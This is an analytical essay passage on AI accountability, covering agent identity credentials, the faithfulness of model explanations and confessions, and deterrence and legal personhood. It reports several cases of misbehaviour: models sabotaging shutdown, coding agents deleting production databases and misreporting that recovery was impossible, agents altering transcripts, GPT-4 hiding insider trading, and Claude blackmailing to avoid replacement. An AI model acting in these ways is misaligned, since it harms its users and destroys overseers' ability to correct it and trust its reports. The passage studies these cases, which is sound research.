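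Bertina and Shakeri conclude that a claim such as "this model has promised not to do that again" is technically empty. That seems right about the model alone. The company can make the claim true by adding a filter or training the model further, but then the promise is the company's. They also argue that a model, unlike a human counsellor, can't be said to be the same individual repeating a mistake, because the evidence consists of statistical patterns across many separate calls. This is less of an obstacle than they suggest. If a thousand conversations with the same weights and the same prompt produce the same false rule, an investigator has better evidence of a persistent fault than anyone could get by observing one human adviser.

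Their more worrying point is about what they call moral history, the past decisions and experience that explain present conduct. A human counsellor remembers at least some of this. A deployed model's history is spread across its training data, weights, safety policies, people's ratings of earlier answers, and how the company used the model. The institutions involved control most of this history, and outsiders can hardly trace it. The customer with the false refund rule would see none of it, even in the full chat log. Bertina and Shakeri argue this point without measuring it, but it follows fairly directly from who holds the documents.

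Retirement can remove even more of the history. When a developer withdraws a model, customers lose access to it, and the developer decides whether to keep the weights. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its models. According to Arbel and colleagues, one reason was the safety risk from models that act to avoid shutdown, since a model might accept retirement more readily if its weights would be kept. They object that this would not work if the agent with the goals is an instance or a swarm, because keeping the weights would not preserve that agent.

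There is a little experimental evidence about what models treat as their own ending. Palisade Research, whose work Arbel and colleagues discuss, gave models tasks on a computer that was due to shut down during the work. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, resistance rose in every model that had already shown it. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. They may be right, but the added sentence also makes the prompt more dramatic, which alone might change what a model writes, and o3 is now an old model.

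If a retired model's weights are preserved, an investigator could run the model again with the original prompt and documents to check whether it still produces the false sentence. But the developer decides who can do this, and a customer with a complaint has no obvious way to demand it. If the developer has published the weights, though, it can't fully retire the model, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running it.

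### Counting the actors in one case

Arbel and colleagues open with an imaginary case set in 2030. A householder's phone suggests that Claude could improve a slow internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small, openly available Qwen models examines the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with all of these systems and announces twenty minutes later that the connection can improve by 60%. The householder declines to see the technical details.

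Three months later, two FBI agents visit the householder. The home network has been using other people's access points, including one that belongs to a defense contractor. An unidentified AI system had found known weaknesses in the routers and entered default passwords. Claude investigates at the householder's request and reports that the Qwens had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service, and that something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes. The Qwens no longer exist. MeshBoost blames its users' data, the other systems say they stayed within the householder's instructions, and nobody says the Claude agent is theirs.

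The number of AI actors in this story depends on the unit. Counting by weights gives Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen, plus whatever Alexa and MeshBoost run on. Counting by instances gives eighteen Claudes, several Qwens, at least one GPT, Alexa and the MeshBoost systems, and possibly a nineteenth Claude, since no one knows whether the build that approved the route was one of the eighteen. Counting by personas, the householder met only two on the Saturday, Claude and Alexa. If the unit is an agent with its memory, the Claudes could be one agent writing to a shared file or eighteen with separate notes, and it is unclear from the story which. Everything that cooperated might form a single group, or two if the unidentified Claude was working for somebody else. Counting by products gives four: the Claude app, the GPT-based service, Alexa and MeshBoost. The Qwens are hard to count by product, because anyone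 can run an openly released model without a product or a company behind it.

The Claude that investigates is presumably a new instance, which knows about that Saturday only from stored records. It is an outsider if Claude is identified with the instance, but it is investigating itself if Claude is identified with the weights or the brand.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator might want to establish in this case. Thin identity ties each AI action to the human or company behind it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with its own coherent goals.

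Human liability needs thin identity because nobody can judge whether a person was careless until they know whose agent acted. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in which the culprit is a stranger who tricks GPT-7 into taking over home networks. GPT-7 then starts fifteen Qwens, which trap an innocent Claude. If a log named only Claude, people would wrongly suspect Anthropic or the householder. Everyone who uses agents also runs some risk of liability, which gives them a reason to prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity. Banks face a similar problem with money laundering, which is why they have to verify who their customers are.

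For accountability, it hardly matters whether there was one Claude or nineteen, because each action needs to be traceable to a person or a company.

The argument for thick identity starts from the limits of human liability. If a Walmart employee murdered several people, it would be perverse for the law to be able to punish only Walmart. The managers usually can't know what an employee is planning or watch everyone all day, but the employee can prevent the killings by not committing them. Arbel and colleagues think that people who use AI agents are in the managers' position. The agents make many decisions that no human reviews and pursue goals that no human fully knows, so the law should be able to give the agents themselves a reason to behave.

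A penalty has this effect only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. Suppose instead that each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then readily confess to everything Betty does, or give Betty her property before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two agents when their goals are separate and as one when they share them. The same question applies to the seventeen copies of Claude, but nobody knows whether they share goals.

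The reasoning is sound, but applying it requires knowing the systems' goals. Arbel and colleagues define an agent by its behavior, as something that acts as if it were rationally pursuing a coherent set of goals, which lets them avoid the question of consciousness. They concede that two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers can't yet determine the goals from the weights. A court would be no better able to identify them. They propose letting the boundaries between agents emerge by having AI systems run "algorithmic corporations", which would own property and belong to identifiable people.

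The case for thick identity also depends on penalties changing how an AI system behaves. If they didn't, thick identity would lose much of its legal purpose, while thin identity would be useful either way. Developers would still have some need for thick identity. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, but it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the system consists of millions of instances.

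### Supplying identity from outside

Since nothing inside a model settles its identity, several researchers and officials want to attach one to it. An early proposal, Alan Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), would give instances, such as a single chat session, identifiers that others could use to look up information about them. Arbel and colleagues think this might solve the thin problem but not the thick one.

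The identifier would usually come with a signed credential. An issuer, such as a company's identity service, checks who operates an agent, then gives the agent a secret key and a certificate listing the operator, the agent's permissions and an expiry date. The agent signs each request with the key, and the website that receives it can verify the signature and the certificate. If the agent starts a helper, it can pass on a narrower set of permissions, so the helper's actions still lead back to the same operator. The issuer can revoke the certificate if something goes wrong.

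Many agents today have no identifier of their own. In August 2026, *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warned that people commonly share their passwords with agents. A website then records the agent's actions as the customer's. Other agents carry an API key, a fixed string of characters that gives anyone who has it access to a service, so it doesn't prove who is using it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. It considers this achievable inside a company with existing standards, but harder with consumers' agents, because a shop has little control over them and may not be able to tell them from people. The post also cautions against relying on human approval. People who get constant permission requests learn to click "allow" without reading, and a record of that click is weak evidence of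 what they meant to authorise.

The official work is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, asked in February 2026 how organisations should identify agents and what information an identity must include. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* continued NIST's series of posts in October. In November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still using public comments to decide the scope of its project, according to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the US official Doug Cossa acknowledged that federal agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

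Members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed going further in September 2026, when they introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act after a series of incidents that included a July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, 2026), the bill would have NIST write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of the agents on a network, verifying who built and who operates each one on more than "a vendor's word", and revoking an agent's access at any time. NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

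A company can use an inventory of this sort to see what is running on its own network, but a public registry would make such information available to everyone else. A draft summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) proposes a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, with power to remove products quickly when they violate consumers' trust. Registered agents would have to make clear to other websites that they had valid authorisation.

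A valid signature proves that the sender had the key, but not that the sender obtained it honestly, that the agent was running the model described in its certificate, or that the agent did what its operator wanted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that two agents running the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways if their contexts differ, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. An attacker can therefore reuse a trusted agent's identity in an untrusted context.

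Technical permission does not settle legal responsibility either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who authorised it had the right to do so. For instance, an employee might give an agent a valid credential for a purchase that only the finance director may approve. The paper proposes a form of thin identity with a legal guarantee, in which an independent registry would link every AI system to at least one identified legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can be sued.

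Openly released models are the hardest to cover. A developer can attach an identifier to every instance on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on a private machine with no identifier or a false one. NIST's project doesn't cover this case because it concerns agents in enterprise settings and excludes those from unknown sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains. The remaining option is for banks, shops and websites to turn away any agent without a credential they recognise. Blycha and colleagues recommend that organisations admit only registered agents, but they list participants outside the framework among its limits.

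In the householder's case, "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" was a name that some program had reported for itself. A signed credential could have shown whether anyone had issued that name, and to whom. Such a credential would not have kept an unregistered Qwen off the neighbours' networks, because their routers required only a default password.

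## Can a model give a true account of why it produced an output?

A credential can show whose agent acted, but not why it acted that way. A forum needs to know why in order to judge the conduct fairly and, even more, to get it corrected. Suppose a customer asks the airline's chatbot why it gave a false refund rule and gets the reply that it used an old version of the policy. If that is true, the airline should remove the old version from its files. But if the system prompt caused the error, removing the old version won't fix it, and a regulator who accepted the chatbot's explanation will have closed the case too early.

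A model produces an explanation of its output in the same way it produced the output. It has learned from many human explanations how people account for mistakes, so it can write a convincing account whether or not it has access to the cause. It may have some access, because it can draw on its internal activity from earlier in the conversation as well as on the words. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reports the factors that actually produced the output, and they have found several ways to test for this.

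### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterward, because the model can use it when writing the answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. After a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

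*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the test to twelve models with published weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed that option was correct. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

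Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. A second grading method gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% in 2025 to 74.8%, but Young thinks this is probably due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model, so the results are not good evidence of a big improvement. The test may also slightly understate how often models acknowledge hints, since Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model whose answers vary between runs could switch to the hinted option by chance.

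Models were most likely to acknowledge hints that looked like cheating. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor and 35.5% of those that told the model it had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for complaints about ordinary chatbots, where pressure from a customer is a more likely cause of a false answer than a stolen answer key.

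Customers often see only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning text. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to pick one option, and people taking a multiple-choice test don't usually add their reasons either. In either case, someone who wants to know about the hint's influence needs the reasoning text, and the company decides whether to provide it.

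*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no artificial hints planted in them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly.

Written reasoning may also be less useful with newer models because they need it less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A forum therefore can't learn much about a model released at the end of 2026 from an earlier model's good score on Young's test at the start of that year.

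### Asking a model about a planted thought

Explanations after the fact are harder to test, because researchers first have to know what was going on inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by adding a known pattern to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To get the pattern, Lindsey recorded the activations while the model responded to a request to talk about a certain word, then subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stood for that word. Lindsey then added this pattern while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

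Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials with no planted concept, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a concept before naming it, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even the successful replies included details about how the concept felt, which Lindsey could not verify and suspects the model may have made up.

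In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model whether it had meant to say something, which is closer to what a forum would ask. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it were the model's own reply. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model's answer depends at least partly on its earlier internal activity. It also means that someone with access to the activations can make a model claim, perhaps sincerely, an intention it never had.

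What a model reports about its internal states can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reported them only 0.3% of the time. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied any planting, its middle layers contained a clear signal of it that faded in the last layers before the output, so a model's denial is weak evidence that nothing was planted.

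Self-reports about behavior are worse. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would act in various situations and compared their answers with what they did. The correlation was only +0.04, and the models understated their harmful behavior. Asking each model which of two situations was more likely to make it behave a certain way raised the correlation to +0.22. But asking about AI assistants in general gave +0.16, so much of what a model reports about itself seems to be general knowledge about chatbots. A customer who wants to know whether an assistant often gets refund rules wrong would learn more from its test results than from asking it.

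### Training models to confess

A company can also train a model to report its own misconduct. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer. The training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how good the main answer was, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't lower the main answer's reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the method has a low rate of missed misconduct. It proposes a variant in which a small set of added weights produces the honest report. These weights are switched off while the model does its normal work, so training them can't make the model worse at that work.

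A model can also confess falsely, which matters just as much to a forum. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about traits they had never been trained to have, such as making up citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model used as a harmless control confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals about engagement and data that nobody had trained it to have. The details largely followed the wording of the question.

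These error rates matter more when the misconduct is rare. Suppose that five models in a hundred have a certain fault and always admit it when asked. If the other 95 falsely confess 20% of the time, there will be 19 false confessions for every five true ones. If they falsely confess 2.5% of the time, there will be about two. So the same confession might be nearly worthless from one model and a strong lead from another, and a forum can't tell which without knowing the model's error rate.

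Anthropic already uses a related method at scale. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction for Claude to assess, after each response, whether the conversation was harmful. With this instruction, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which may also make errors. Assessing harm is also easier than explaining why a model produced an output, because anyone who reads the conversation can see what the user asked for and whether Claude refused.

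### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, SaaStr.AI founder Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live production database during a code freeze, in which it was supposed to change nothing. In screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent described the deletion as a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show all changes before making them. When prompted to rate the severity of the damage, it gave a score of 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware.

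The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly covers database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either is possible, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

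The claim about panic is harder to check, since it is unclear what record could show that a program had panicked. Replit began separating development databases from production ones, which suggests that the agent should never have been able to reach the live data. NDTV quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit evidently did not regard the agent's confession as settling the matter.

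PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a similar accident on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in a single nine-second call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken.

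A reader can check such a list against the written rules and the record of the call. But anyone with those two documents could have written the list, so it is no evidence that the agent could identify what caused the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warned that some details of the story came from the chatbot's own report. That caution applies, for example, to the claim that the agent meant to fix a mismatch in login credentials. Records can confirm that the mismatch existed, but that would not establish that it was the reason for the deletion.

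Crane put more weight on the systems around the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's interface let one call delete a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens had very broad permissions. A person could fix each of these problems, but a confession about broken rules draws attention to the model, the only participant that cannot fix them.

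In both cases, people could compare the agent's words with records that the agent had not written. Investigators can't always count on having such records. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined.

### Translating internal activity into text

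If a model's own explanations are unreliable, an investigator could try to read its internal activity instead. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that does this with two extra copies of the model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain a good deal of information about the activation.

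The tool has found things that did not appear in models' written output. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the tool's descriptions suggested in 16% of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never wrote this down. On a well-known coding benchmark, the figure was 26%. In conversations with real users who had agreed to share their data, it was less than 1%, which makes it less likely that the tool reports suspicion everywhere.

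Anthropic also trained a small model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor with the new tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. This is progress, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time on what Anthropic calls a toy model.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text, but the text didn't contain it. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that the training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activations and doesn't explicitly reward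 faithful ones. They therefore corroborated their findings with other methods. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so an investigator would have to pick a few moments in a long task to examine.

Other tools, such as the J-lens, look for particular concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version of the J-lens that filters out some of the noise in its readings. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work with quicker results. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate model activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They are probably better suited to an investigation, where somebody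 has time to check a surprising result.

### Evidence or testimony

People also invent reasons for what they do. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, none of the shoppers mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Courts don't require perfect self-knowledge from witnesses, so it would be unfair to require it from a model.

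Courts nevertheless give weight to what witnesses say, partly because witnesses can be punished for lying. A witness also usually saw the events and remembers some of them, and people who know the witness can testify about their honesty. A model that explains an old output may be a new instance working from a transcript. It faces no penalty for lying, and its account may follow the wording of the question, as the harmless control model's confession did. People are suggestible too, but lawyers and judges have long experience with the errors human witnesses make and little with models that developers replace every few months.

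An investigator can rerun a model, but not a human witness, if someone has kept the model's weights, instructions and documents. Suppose the airline's chatbot cites the old policy document as the source of the false rule it gave a customer. An engineer could put the customer's question to the same model a hundred times with the document and a hundred times without it. If the false rule appeared sixty times in the first set and twice in the second, the engineer could conclude that the document made a difference without relying on the chatbot's explanation.

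A forum should therefore treat a model's explanation as evidence to check rather than as testimony. Anyone about to act on an easily checked claim, such as the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible, should check it first. A confession or a stated motive is a reason to investigate, with more weight if the model is known to have a low rate of false confessions. An airline that has to explain a false refund rule shouldn't be allowed to just forward the chatbot's apology. It could send the engineer who ran the two hundred tests, who can answer questions about them and has a reason not to lie.

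## Would penalties or legal personhood bind an AI system?

The airline's engineer has a reason not to lie to a regulator, because a lie could cost her the job. A penalty might give an AI agent a similar reason. Economists usually analyse deterrence with a calculation that Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968): a would-be offender refrains if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. With AI agents, the expected penalty also depends on something that is seldom in doubt with people, which is whether the penalty lands on the one who acted. An agent should refrain if:

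chance of detection × chance of correct attribution × chance that the penalty reaches the same agent × penalty > gain

Suppose an AI agent runs an online travel shop, with instructions to make as much money as it can, and could keep $100 by ignoring refunds it owes. The fine for this is $1,000. There is a 50% chance that somebody notices. If somebody does, there is a 40% chance that investigators trace the decision to the right agent. If they do, there is a 30% chance that the agent is still running and still has its money when the fine arrives.

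| Invented case | Detection | Attribution | Penalty reaches the same agent | Most the agent can lose | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | $1,000 | $60 |
| The agent can't easily vanish | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $1,000 | $180 |
| The same, but it owns only $300 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $300 | $54 |
| The same, with better tracing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $300 | $108 |

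In the starting case, the agent does better by keeping the refunds. Making it harder for the agent to vanish changes that, but only if the agent has $1,000 to lose. With assets of $300, even a penalty that always reached the right agent would cost it $60 on average. Raising the fine wouldn't help either, because the agent already has too little to pay what a court orders (it is "judgment-proof"). Better tracing does help, so signed credentials and reliable logs can partly substitute for a larger fine.

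Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence. In the second row, if an honest agent has a 10% chance of paying the $1,000 fine by mistake, honesty costs $100 on average and cheating costs $180. The difference is only $80, so the agent would again do better to cheat.

A penalty can deter an agent only if it takes away something the agent wants, and still wants when the penalty arrives. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task loses nothing if someone fines it next month. The agent also has to know about the penalty and weigh it fairly consistently against the gain from breaking the rule. Arbel and colleagues try to rely on weaker assumptions. They argue that almost any long-term goal requires money, energy and above all computing power, so taking these away should matter to an agent whatever it wants. That seems plausible for an agent that runs for months, but much less so for an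 instance that answers one question and ends.

Retraining and deletion are not punishments in this sense, although people often call them that. If a developer retrains a model that gave false refund rules, the model may improve without ever having known that anyone objected, because retraining changes its dispositions rather than giving it a reason to refrain. Deletion stops a model from doing further harm, as prison stops a burglar, but another copy may behave the same way. Either could deter a model that anticipated it and wanted to avoid it, but the threat could also backfire. In Palisade Research's experiments, models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again, and an agent that evades its overseers makes everything else it does harder to detect.

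### How models respond to stated penalties

Researchers have tested parts of this calculation, mostly in simulations. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a struggling firm. The model received an insider tip about a merger, although its manager had made clear that the firm disapproved of insider trading. The researchers then varied the instructions in five steps, from authorities almost never prosecuting insider trading to authorities actively pursuing it.

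GPT-4 used the tip less often as the risk rose, much as the deterrence calculation predicts, but it never stopped. When it used the tip, it hid this from its manager at every level of risk. Discouragingly, the penalty reduced the offence but not the concealment that makes offences hard to detect. However, GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a newer one might behave better or worse.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, examined penalties that agents impose on one another. Several copies of a model played a game in which each could contribute to a common fund or keep its money and still benefit from what the others paid in. Each round, players chose between a group whose members could pay to punish free riders and a group without punishment. Some conventional models reached and sustained a high level of cooperation. Reasoning models, such as those in OpenAI's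 o1 series, cooperated less and often free-rode. The result suggests that deterrence may not get easier as models get better at reasoning, because a better reasoner may also be better at noticing when it can gain by cheating.

Ordinary commercial pressure can be enough to make agents break rules. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues gave twelve models jobs in 40 scenarios where performance targets conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety constraint. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of the models between 30% and 50%. When later asked to evaluate the same actions, the models often recognised them as unethical. Most of these models therefore seem to have known the rule well enough to follow it. The lowest rate means that developers can train a model that rarely gives in to such pressure.

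The evidence on promises is thinner. *Empty Commitments* and *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* mostly tested whether models understood what they could promise and who could release them from a promise. A simulation run by the company Andon Labs in early 2026 came closer to testing whether a model will keep a promise that costs it money. Claude Opus 4.6 ran an imaginary vending-machine business, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model told a customer it would refund an expired snack, then decided to keep the money. Nothing in the simulation punished it for this. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it may have thought there was no real customer to cheat.

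That problem affects much of this research. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% when it wrote that the situation was probably a test. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it thinks somebody is watching, which would make it a good candidate for deterrence. Another is that it sees a test as a question with a right answer, in which case we can infer little from its behavior about how it would respond to a fine.

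None of these experiments took anything away from a model after it misbehaved. The researchers described a penalty in the prompt, and the model wrote what an agent in that position might do. This may matter less than it seems to, since a penalty would serve its legal purpose if agents reliably behaved as if it mattered to them. But the models did not do so reliably, and a legislator could not tell from this research how large a fine for AI agents should be.

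### Training agents to obey the law

If agents respond unreliably to penalties, developers could try to make them obey the law regardless of their incentives. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an order to commit a crime, as a conscientious official should. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would do whatever their principals wanted as long as the principals could get away with it.

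O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law place duties directly on AI agents. They think programmers no longer need to translate each statute into code, as earlier writers on computers and law often assumed, because language models can read laws and reason about how they apply. In their terms, an agent could be a legal actor, which has duties, without being a legal person, which also has rights, such as the rights to own property and sue. A court could not fine the agent, but the duty would give developers a standard to train and test against, and people could still be liable when an agent broke the law.

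The proposal has a large advantage over deterrence because it doesn't depend on any of the chances in the travel-shop example. A law-following agent would pay the refunds even if nobody could detect a failure to pay and it had no assets. It might also avoid offences that nobody had thought to forbid explicitly. Arbel and colleagues cite David Byrd's *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025), in which trading agents learned to inflate a share price and then sell, though no human had asked them to do either.

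Training an agent to obey the law reliably is difficult. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still do so in the bedroom. An agent trained on clear cases of fraud might likewise miss an unusual one. The law is often unclear, and many offences depend on intent, which is hard to establish in software. An agent that refused every legally doubtful request would be useless to a business, but people could easily talk it into a crime if it accepted any clever legal argument. Anyone with a copy of an openly released model can also try to retrain it to disregard the law.

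Training an agent to obey the law is compatible with deterring it from misconduct, and an agent that usually obeys would need less deterrence. But O'Keefe's proposal addresses only the agent's conduct, so it doesn't settle who pays the customer when an obedient agent makes an honest mistake about a refund.

### Electronic persons and the right to own things

An AI system could pay for its own mistakes only if it could own something, which is one reason lawmakers have considered legal personhood. A legal person doesn't need a mind or moral worth. Companies and universities are legal persons because it is convenient to be able to sue them and sign contracts with them.

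In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling damage caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long term, treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was a recommendation and created no rights for any machine.

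More than 150 experts in AI, law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against the Parliament's proposal for electronic personhood in 2018. They thought that it overestimated what robots could do and that none of the usual models for legal status fitted. They argued that a robot could not have a human being's status, which would bring rights to dignity and fair pay, and that a company's status assumes that people direct the company. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In 2019, one of its expert groups concluded that liability law did not require it, since the harm that such systems cause can and should be attributable to existing persons. By October 2020 the Parliament had reversed its position, and in a new resolution on liability it asked lawmakers to start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

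The letter's argument about companies holds up better today than its argument about capabilities. Agents can now run a shop or negotiate a contract, which few people expected in 2018. But greater capability doesn't give an agent assets, and an electronic person without assets could be sued but couldn't pay.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein approach the question of assets through a concern about very capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. At present, people may switch off or retrain such a system at will and keep everything it produces. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if neither attacked, but each has reason to strike first because attacking is the better choice for it, whatever the other does.

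They argue that a promise not to switch the system off would not change much, since neither side could trust it. They propose instead giving AI systems a few private-law rights: to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs. Each side could then keep making small gains from trade, and would lose its future gains by attacking. Their argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

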